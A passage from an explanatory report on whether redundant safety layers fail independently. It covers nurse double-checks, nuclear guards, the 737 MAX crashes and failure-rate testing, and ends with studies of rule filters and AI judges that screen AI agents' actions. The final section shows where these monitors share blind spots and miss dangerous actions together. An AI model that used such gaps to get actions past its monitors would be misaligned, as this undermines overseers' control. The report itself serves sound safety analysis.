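or 0.5% of the time. Now suppose that a primed second nurse simply accepts the first nurse's answer on 80% of occasions and checks properly on the rest. The second nurse misses 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 82% of wrong doses, and 4.1% of all doses reach patients with an error. The hospital has the same staff and the same signatures in both cases, but the second nurse reduces errors tenfold in one and by less than a fifth in the other.

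Independent checks do not remove every shared cause of error. If the handwriting on a prescription is unclear, both nurses may misread it in the same way, just as programs written by separate programmers may fail on the same difficult input.

Nurses often skip the parts of a check that would catch the most dangerous mistakes. In one children's hospital that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses followed the double-checking policy for only 30% of dose calculations. In a simulation of giving opioids, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient even though a double-check could have caught them. In 14 of these, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not notice the mistake.

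The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient safety organisation, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. The data include 36 independent checks, which are too few to show whether such checks work, so they do not contradict ISMP's position. However, they undermine a safety case that credits independent checks on the basis of a written policy or a second signature.

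### How an extra guard can reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. His argument applies to equivalence claims because operators often offer extra people to compensate for a missing device, and analysts usually assume that an extra layer can do no harm.

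Sagan gave three reasons. One is that guards can share a cause of failure, since any new guard may be an infiltrator who can help attackers defeat all the others. If each recruit has a 1% chance of being an infiltrator, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* recounts Sagan's comparison with an aircraft, where extra engines protect against losing them all but also increase the chance that one explodes.

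The second reason is diffused responsibility, which Sagan calls social shirking. Unlike redundant pumps, guards know about each other, and each may make less effort, believing somebody else will notice an intruder. The third reason is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel well protected. Something similar happened in 1985, when NASA's review of the shuttle boosters cited the second O-ring as a reason to accept damage to the first.

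Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's performance but notes that there are no public data on the strength of these effects. How many guards are enough depends heavily on the model. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. If each guard has effectiveness p, and one success among n guards is enough, the force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

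| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under the first model, adding a third guard already makes the site slightly less secure. Under the last, extra guards keep helping, but the gains soon become small. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not think that effectiveness collapses at six guards.

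Bunn also describes how extra guards can help each other. A larger force may stand and fight when a smaller one, expecting to lose, might run away. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for an infiltrator to act alone. And one traitor is a serious problem when five guards face three attackers, but probably not when there are twenty guards.

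The evidence for Sagan's three mechanisms is uneven. Shared causes are well documented in engineering, and Bunn cites interviews suggesting that some nuclear plants responded to new security rules with longer shifts and weaker background checks, either of which could affect many guards at once. Koyama and colleagues cite qualitative studies of nurses as evidence for diffused responsibility. They also mention deference to senior colleagues, which researchers observed directly in the trial with a simulated patient. The evidence for overcompensation comes more from individual cases. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system and found support for two of the three hypotheses, including shared causes, but a simulation depends on assumed strengths and cannot measure the real ones.

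Bunn suggests using data from exercises in which mock attackers with weapons like those in laser tag try to break into a plant. But the guards know when an exercise is happening, so they are unlikely to shirk. The exercises can show whether an alert force is large enough, but they probably overstate how well the same people perform on an uneventful night.

### The pilots' response on the Boeing 737 MAX

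The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If either of two sensors indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Faulty sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

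*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended activation, correct it immediately and, if the movement continued, follow a procedure that includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. On this basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the equipment requirements would be, so the pilots' expected response replaced some engineered protection. Boeing's assumption about the pilots was consistent with FAA guidance.

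Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the controls become heavier and notice the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, that fault also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. The three crews who faced this combination responded differently.

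| Flight | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight of the same aircraft | After several activations, the captain switched off the motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | The crew countered repeated activations, more than 20 of them in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | The crew apparently switched off the motor after two activations, but the nose remained too low; the motor later came back on and MCAS acted again | Crashed |

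Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt also stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. But the flights do show that the simulator tests gave pilots an easier task than the one crews later faced. Like the stuck gauge at Buncefield, the faulty sensor both started the scenario and weakened a layer meant to stop it.

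Suppose that crews fail to respond in time to 1% of unintended activations without other alerts and 30% of those with them. If sensor faults cause 80% of activations, the pilots' overall PFD is

(0.2 × 0.01) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.242

or 24 times the figure from a simulator that leaves out the alerts. More tests of the same kind would make the 1% more precise without bringing it any closer to 24%.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure that described the likely symptoms and required pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The second crash happened four months later, and the NTSB then made seven recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it asked that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly consider every alert that could accompany the hazard, and that the FAA develop better methods for validating such assumptions. It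 also recommended displays that make the most urgent action clear. A joint FAA-industry study had pointed out in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

### Exchanging a person and an automatic stop

Before a human reviewer replaces an automatic stop, the operator of the system needs good answers to several questions:

- Can the reviewer understand the problem and stop the process in the time available, even at the busiest moment?
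- Does the reviewer see evidence that the failed device or the person who made the mistake did not supply?
- How often did reviewers succeed in tests that reproduced everything else the same fault would cause?
- Will the reviewer still pay attention after months of false alarms, and feel free to overrule a senior colleague?
- What failure probability must the reviewer achieve on the cases that the remaining layers miss?

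The answer to the last question often determines whether the claim holds. If the stop has a PFD of 0.01 and the reviewer can be credited with only 0.1, replacing the stop with the reviewer makes joint failures ten times as frequent, assuming both would fail independently of the remaining layers. Adding a second reviewer from the same workgroup does not make up the difference. The replacement could still be justified if the stop shared a sensor with another layer and the reviewer does not. The same questions apply to people who review the actions of an AI system.

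When an automatic stop replaces a person, the main concern is losing whatever else the person used to notice. A stop acts only on the conditions its designers specified. Suppose the person misses 10% of all dangerous situations, while the stop misses 1% of those it is designed to detect and all of the others. If a share u of situations falls outside its design, its PFD is 0.01(1 − u) + u, which reaches 0.1 when u is about 9%. Above that share, the stop is worse than the person it replaced, even though it performs ten times better in tests that contain only situations it is designed to detect.

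The designers also have to consider what happens when the stop acts by mistake. MCAS was an automatic safeguard, and its false activations created an emergency that pilots had to resolve. If people must handle such failures, the safety case still depends on them, and they may need more practice than before because they now intervene rarely.

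## How much testing an equivalence claim needs

If an operator claims that a reviewer misses one case in ten, or that an automatic stop misses one in a hundred, the safety case needs evidence for that figure. Tests are the most direct evidence. The number of tests needed depends on how rare the failures are and on whether the measure has to meet a fixed target or match another measure.

### What a clean record proves

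Suppose an operator tests a switch n times and it never fails. If its true PFD is p and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without a particular complication.

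| PFD to demonstrate | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so demonstrating 0.001 then takes about 4,700 tests. The operator has to decide beforehand how many tests to run and how many failures to allow, because someone who keeps testing until the limit looks low enough gets several chances to pass.

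A good switch can also fail the test. If its true PFD is 0.0005, half the target of 0.001, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. For an 80% chance, it would need a PFD of about 0.00007.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real demands. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and adds two conditions that a larger sample does not satisfy. The test inputs must represent those that occur in use, and good results must carry over to inputs outside the test set. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 situations repeated 30 times, and the outcome depends only on the situation, they provide as much evidence as 100 tests, and the limit is 0.03 rather than 0.001.

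Upper limits on failure rates are a poor basis for comparing two measures. Suppose the old switch passed 300 tests and its replacement passed 600, with no failures. The limits are 0.01 and 0.005, but the replacement looks twice as good only because it went through more tests. A cautious limit for the old switch also makes it easier for the new one to match. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative limits can backfire in this way when used in further calculations, and recommends using all the available information about the likely failure rate instead.

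### Testing layers separately

Two independent layers, each with a PFD of 0.01, fail together on one demand in 10,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence by testing the layers together takes 30,000 demands. Confirming each layer's PFD separately with 95% confidence takes 300 tests per layer, or 600 in total. The confidence that both PFDs are right is then only 90%, but about 370 tests per layer would raise it to 95%.

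The reduction in testing depends entirely on assuming that the layers fail independently. Without that assumption, the 600 tests show only that the layers fail together on no more than one demand in a hundred, which the tests of either layer alone would have shown.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of whether AI agents can complete dangerous tasks. Suppose a task has two steps, and a hidden condition that lasts for the whole attempt is present with probability r. The agent succeeds at both steps if the condition is present and fails both if it is absent. Testing the steps separately gives a success rate of r for each, and multiplying these gives r², but the agent actually completes the task with probability r. Similarly, an engineer who multiplied the separate failure rates of two alarms that freeze on the same cold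 days would underestimate how often both fail.

If the remaining layer is easy to test, the operator can reduce the testing of the new layer by giving it only the demands that the remaining layer misses. Suppose the remaining layer has a PFD of 0.1 and the joint failure probability must be below 0.0001. The new layer may then fail on at most one in a thousand of those missed demands. Collecting 3,000 misses still takes about 30,000 demands on the remaining layer, but the new layer only has to handle the 3,000. This helps most when the new layer is a person whose time is expensive.

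### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the old measure fails 5 of 100 tests and its replacement fails 10 of another 100. A standard test finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.18), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points. The results are therefore consistent with failure rates of 5% for the old measure and 17% for the replacement.

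A significance test assumes that the two measures are equal and checks whether the data contradict this. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result may mean that the measures are equivalent or that too few tests were run to detect a difference. An operator who treats a non-significant result as proof of equivalence has a reason to test less, because small samples rarely produce significant differences.

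### Fixing a margin in advance

To support a claim of equivalence, the operator first chooses a margin δ, the largest acceptable difference in failure rate. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) sets out two versions of the test. Let d be the replacement's failure rate minus the old measure's.

- For non-inferiority, the one-sided 95% upper limit for d must be below δ.
- For equivalence, the whole 90% confidence interval for d must lie between −δ and δ, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

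A safety case usually needs only non-inferiority, because nobody objects to a replacement that fails less often.

The margin should come from the risk the safety case allows. Suppose demands get past the remaining layers 0.02 times a year and the old measure fails on 5% of them, which gives 0.001 accidents a year. If the limit is 0.0012, the replacement may fail on up to 6%, so the margin is 1 percentage point. The operator runs both measures on the same 2,000 simulated demands, all of a kind the remaining layers miss.

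| | Replacement works | Replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old measure works | 1,876 | 24 |
| Old measure fails | 20 | 80 |

The old measure fails on 100 demands and the replacement on 104, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Only the 44 demands on which the measures disagree affect the uncertainty. The standard error is roughly √44/2,000, or 0.33 percentage points, and the 90% interval is

0.2 ± (1.645 × 0.33), or about −0.35 to 0.75 percentage points

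The upper end is below 1, so the replacement passes. With a margin of 0.5 it would fail, and the operator would need about 6,600 demands at the same failure rates to pass.

Testing both measures on the same demands narrows the interval considerably. If the operator had tested each measure on a separate set of 2,000 demands and found the same two failure rates, the interval would run from −0.94 to 1.34, and the replacement would fail the equivalence test.

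An operator who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always pick one that fits. If the operator sets the margin beforehand, the equivalence claim can fail, as it did in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), where none of the four main comparisons of safeguards for AI agents fell within the margin set in advance.

Close comparisons require a very large number of tests when failures are rare. Suppose both measures have a PFD of 0.001 and the operator wants to show that the replacement is at most 10% worse. With separate sets of demands, this takes about 540,000 tests of each measure, even if their failure rates in the tests are identical. Showing that the replacement's PFD is below 0.001 takes only 3,000 tests without a failure, but like the risk test for replacing relief valves, this compares the replacement with a fixed figure and not with the old measure.

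### How small losses add up

A margin allows some loss each time an operator replaces a measure. If seven successive replacements are each 10% worse than the one before, the failure rate rises by a factor of

1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

A measure that began with a PFD of 0.001 now has one of 0.00195, although every replacement was within its margin. Increases in PFD also multiply across a stack. If an operator replaces each of three independent layers with one that has a PFD 10% higher, the joint failure probability rises by 33%.

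To prevent this, the operator can compare every replacement with the original measure rather than with the measure it directly replaces. The original may no longer exist, so the operator should keep the test demands and a record of how the original performed on each. But test demands from ten years ago may no longer represent current demands.

Another option is to divide one margin among all the expected replacements. To keep the total loss over seven replacements within 10%, each may be at most about 1.4% worse than the last. But the number of tests needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so showing equivalence within 1.4% takes about fifty times as many tests as showing it within 10%. For most equipment, comparing each replacement with the original is more realistic.

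### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, even the simplest test would take too long. Civil aircraft regulators expect certain catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to see one failure in a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

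| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1.1 million years |
| 10 | About 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | About 114 years |

A developer might instead remove faults one by one and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the developers removed the first six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

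Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found a similar slowdown in tests of a command and control system. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, because the most frequent failures tend to appear first.

They also work out what an assessor can conclude from failure-free operation. If the assessor starts with no other knowledge of the system and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

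t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 10% chance of another 9,000. For a 50% chance of a billion more, the assessor would need to have seen a billion already. Strong evidence from other sources can improve these odds, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence rather than the test.

Splitting the system into diverse versions does not solve the problem. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the failure rate of a three-version system by a factor of more than 300.

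Past projects cannot supply the missing figure either. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten projects whose versions rarely failed together, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance that the next project's versions fail together more often.

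Testing is more practical for layers that face few demands. If a system receives one input a month and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually take much longer than a tenth of a second to process each input.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and stress that they never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers now make very large simulated tests feasible, so other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation and the program that judges its results are correct. If that program misses half of all failures, the limit from a clean record doubles to 6/n. If it cannot detect one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal failures of that kind.

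### A channel that may have no faults

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a way to avoid measuring joint failures for one type of system. The idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems for shutting down its reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The secondary system uses fixed wiring and is much simpler, so its designers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

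Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let p be the probability that A fails on a demand and q the probability that B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, because either channel can shut down the reactor.
2. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
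3. B either has a fault or does not, and this is the same on every demand. When p and q are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore gives no information about whether B has a fault.

The probability that the system fails is then at most p × q. With a PFD of 0.001 for A and a 0.01 chance that B has a fault, it is at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

Unlike the multiplication of two PFDs, this one is valid even if some demands are much harder than others.

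In practice, p and q are estimates, and an assessor may have the same reason to doubt both. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for common causes, suggesting 0.00001, which brings the total to about 0.00002. With that allowance, better evidence about B soon makes little difference. Reducing q from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the total only to 0.000011.

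The argument applies only to some pairs of channels. The two channels should share as little equipment as possible, and engineers have to account for hardware failures separately. The final form of B must also never have failed a test. A single failure would prove that B is not perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.

B must also be perfect with respect to safety, not just its written requirements. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute this to a mistaken idea of how to judge whether those computers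 were healthy. A backup that met such a requirement perfectly would still have given no warning.

The hardest part is justifying q. Testers can count how often A fails, but B is a single design that either has a fault or does not. Even 3,000 tests of B without a failure show only that its PFD is probably below 0.001, not that B is perfect. An assessor using Littlewood and Strigini's formula would need 98 comparable designs that all proved fault-free to reach a q of 0.01 from past experience alone.

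Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence because it covers every input. But a proof may contain mistakes or rest on a wrong description of the plant, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible but admit that nobody has experience of assessing them. Later papers, including *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, examine how failure-free operation should change the estimate.

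An equivalence claim can depend entirely on q. Suppose an existing pair of complex channels has a joint failure probability of 0.00005, and the operator wants to replace one of them with a simple channel. If the other channel's PFD is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the new total including the allowance is 0.00002, and the claim succeeds. If q is 0.1, the total is 0.00011 and the claim fails.

### Asking experts about joint failures

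When neither tests nor this argument can provide a figure, the operator may have to ask experts. The most useful question is how likely the second layer is to fail on a demand where the first has already failed. If the experts were asked only for each layer's PFD, the analyst would have to assume that the layers fail independently.

It helps to break the question down by cause. Suppose that the supervisor in the tank example has a PFD of 0.1 and the high-level switch has a PFD of 0.01. The experts think that 80% of the supervisor's failures come from distraction and 20% from power losses. They expect the switch to fail on 0.5% of demands in the first case and 15% in the second. Given that the supervisor has failed, the switch then fails with probability

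(0.8 × 0.005) + (0.2 × 0.15) = 0.034

which is more than three times its PFD. An expert who thought only of a distracted supervisor would have missed most of this.

The analyst can check the answer by asking how often the supervisor fails when the switch does. The estimate implies that both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.034 = 0.0034. Since the switch fails with probability 0.01, the supervisor must fail in 34% of those cases. If the experts find that figure absurd, at least one of their estimates is wrong. Their first answer also cannot exceed 10%, because the layers would then fail together more often than the switch fails at all.

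Experts should write down their estimates separately before discussing them, so that one confident person does not influence the rest. Suppose five experts put the probability that the switch fails after the supervisor has failed at 1%, 1%, 1%, 3% and 9%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected risk depends on the average, which is 3%, and not on the median of 1%, which suggests independence. The analyst should ask the expert who said 9% why, since that person may know of a shared cause the others overlooked.

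For an equivalence claim, the same experts should answer the question for both the old measure and its replacement. If they are similarly overoptimistic about both, the comparison may still be right. But they may be more optimistic about the replacement because nobody has seen it fail yet.

The evidence on the accuracy of such estimates is not encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby note that techniques for eliciting experts' probabilities have improved considerably, but do not examine how accurate the results are. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck about 500 times as often as several of the British fuel storage studies assumed for such equipment. Boeing expected pilots to respond correctly to an unintended activation of MCAS, but two of the three crews who faced one did not regain control. These cases became known because of accidents, so they probably overstate the typical error. They also concern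 single layers, and joint failures may be harder to estimate because experts see fewer of them. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, anyone who assumed independence would have predicted only about a tenth as many coincident failures as occurred.

An operator can measure the experts' accuracy by having them predict test results. For example, before a trial of 2,000 simulated demands, each expert predicts how often the second layer will fail when the first does. If the first layer fails on 200 demands and the second fails on 20 of those, the rate was 10%, and an expert who predicted 2% was too optimistic by a factor of five. An operator who relies on this expert's estimate for rarer failures should check whether the equivalence claim still holds if the true rate is five times as high. If not, the operator needs more evidence or a replacement that is good enough without credit for independence.

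## Safeguards around AI models: how independently they fail

When a safety layer is called on too rarely for anyone to count joint failures, experts have to estimate them. Most safeguards around AI models are software, so developers can run hundreds of inputs through several safeguards and record which safeguards fail together. Two studies from 2026 did this, one for safeguards on the actions of AI agents and the other for safeguards against harmful requests.

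### Rules and judges for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands or changing files. A single action can delete a company's database, so developers often add safeguards that check each action before the agent carries it out. One kind uses fixed rules to search the action's text for dangerous patterns. Another is an AI judge, a separate model that reads the action and decides whether to allow it.

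Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire tested both kinds in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, running 174 rules and four judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Three judges were Anthropic models and one was from OpenAI. The table shows the results for one of the Anthropic judges, paired with another judge and with the rules.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate observed |
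|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

The two judges each missed 59 dangerous actions, including 29 that both missed. Each judge therefore missed 49% of the actions the other missed. A safety case that credited the second judge with a miss rate of 10.5% would understate its miss rate on the actions the first judge missed by a factor of almost five.

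Suppose an operator keeps one judge and replaces the rules with the other judge. The new layer has a lower miss rate, 10.5% instead of 13.4%, but the number of dangerous actions that get past both layers rises from 7 to 29. An operator who compared only the miss rates of the old and new layers would have approved the change.

The close match between the rules and the prediction is based on only seven actions. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice what independence predicts. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed the equivalence test mentioned earlier, which required a pair's odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. This ratio is the odds that the rules miss an action the judge missed, divided by the odds that they miss one the judge caught. It equals 1 if the failures are independent.

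Three of the four pairs had samples too small to pass even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed a looser test, but so did a pair of judges whose failures were clearly related, so passing that test does not show independence. Yang wrote the test plan after analysing an earlier set of judgments, so the plan is weaker than a fully blind one. Yang concludes that the study detected no dependence between the rules and the judges but did not establish independence. A cautious safety case would therefore use the upper limit of 2.6%.

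### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses the overlap between layers as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is how many equally good, independent layers would have the same joint miss rate as the real stack. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each missed a share g of dangerous actions, all of them together would miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

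n = ln(P) / ln(g)

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

The two judges overlap so much that they count as about 1.3 independent judges. For the rules and the judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119 and P is 0.0125, which gives about 2.06 independent safeguards. The result is slightly above two because the rules and the judge both missed slightly fewer of the same actions than they would have if their failures were independent.

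The lowest possible value is 1 only if all the layers have the same miss rate. Since the joint miss rate cannot exceed that of the best layer, the floor is

ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

The figure is hard to interpret without its floor, as the supervisor and the high-level switch from the tank example show. Their failure probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01, with a geometric mean of about 0.032, so the floor is ln(0.01)/ln(0.032) ≈ 1.33. A result of 1.33 for this pair would mean that the supervisor adds no protection, whereas for two equally good layers it would mean that the second one adds a little.

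The judges could also send an action to a person for review. When Yang counted these escalations as misses, the stacks compared as follows.

| Stack | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor | Dangerous actions that every layer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 27 to 53 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 1.46 | 1.13 | 32 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 7 to 14 |
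| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

On this count, the rules with any single judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together.

The measure gives little information about how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of dangerous actions count as two full layers, although 81% of dangerous actions get past both. Two layers that each miss 1%, with half of those misses in common, count as only 1.15 layers, although only 0.5% get past both. An operator can use the measure to find layers whose failures overlap, but should judge a replacement by the joint miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that get past every layer.

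### How a layer's own score can mislead

Improving a layer's own score does not always improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud computing to the original set, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when escalations counted as misses. To test whether this helped the stack, Yang took each of the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added layer caught. The original rules caught 86 across the four stacks, and the improved rules caught the same 86. Nearly all the newly caught actions were ones that every judge had already caught.

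An operator who replaced the original rules with the improved ones could truthfully report a fifth fewer misses, but those stacks would be no safer. Conversely, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions but caught 9 that the judges had missed, while a fourth judge with a far lower miss rate caught 22.

How an analyst counts escalations can matter even more. The OpenAI judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, far more than any other layer. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting rule.

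| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judge's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Dangerous actions it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

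Yang calls all five changes reversals, although in the last one a partial result became complete. In every case, counting escalations as catches made the judge that escalated most look better.

If a person reviews the escalated actions, the combined miss rate falls between the two extremes. The judge missed 8 dangerous actions outright and escalated 47. The combined miss rate is (8 + 4.7)/560, or about 2.3%, if the reviewer misses one escalated action in ten, and 5.6% if the reviewer misses half. The study had no human reviewers, so it cannot show which figure is realistic. The conditions for crediting a person's response to an alarm also apply here.

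### Unfamiliar actions and changed versions

The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the three collections that Yang used. In the third, they missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). Developers had tuned the rules on one of the first two and added rules after finding gaps with the other. The third mostly covered cloud services and other areas for which nobody had written rules.

Independence is of limited use when the rules miss 53% of dangerous actions, because they still let through about half of what a judge misses. The apparent independence also may not hold on new material. All three collections came from Yang's own project, so Yang also tested 558 risky pieces of code from another team, and every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49 on this code, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on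 the original actions.

An operator may also get a different judge without choosing to. Yang requested a particular version of one Anthropic model, but a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the version name recorded with each reply revealed the change. The substitute judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection and 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules. Anyone who looked only at average performance could therefore have mistaken an effect of the model change for a difference between the collections.

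Two versions of another Anthropic judge differed considerably. The newer version missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly stopped 4 of 379 harmless ones, while a pinned older version missed 21 but wrongly stopped 76. Part of the difference came from how Yang delivered the tasks, because an earlier run recorded as the same older version had 38 misses and 6 false alarms. The overlap between judges was similar in all these runs, and so more stable than any judge's own miss rate. An equivalence claim for an AI judge should therefore specify the exact version and the test conditions.

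### Different AI models, similar mistakes

Using judges from different companies may not make their failures much more independent. Yang added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and compared it with the others on 431 dangerous actions. With escalations counted as misses, the DeepSeek and OpenAI judges together were equivalent to only 1.26 layers, while the DeepSeek judge and the rules were equivalent to 1.83.

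Research on AI-written software has also found shared failures. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, summarises two preprints that adapted Knight and Leveson's experiment by replacing the students with AI models. In one, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents use 23 models to write 48 versions of the original missile-launch program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a factor of three. Three-version systems built from the students' programs had been about 17 times better than single programs.

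The other preprint, by Nogueira and colleagues, covered 224 programming problems and twelve models. Combining five models by majority vote produced less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

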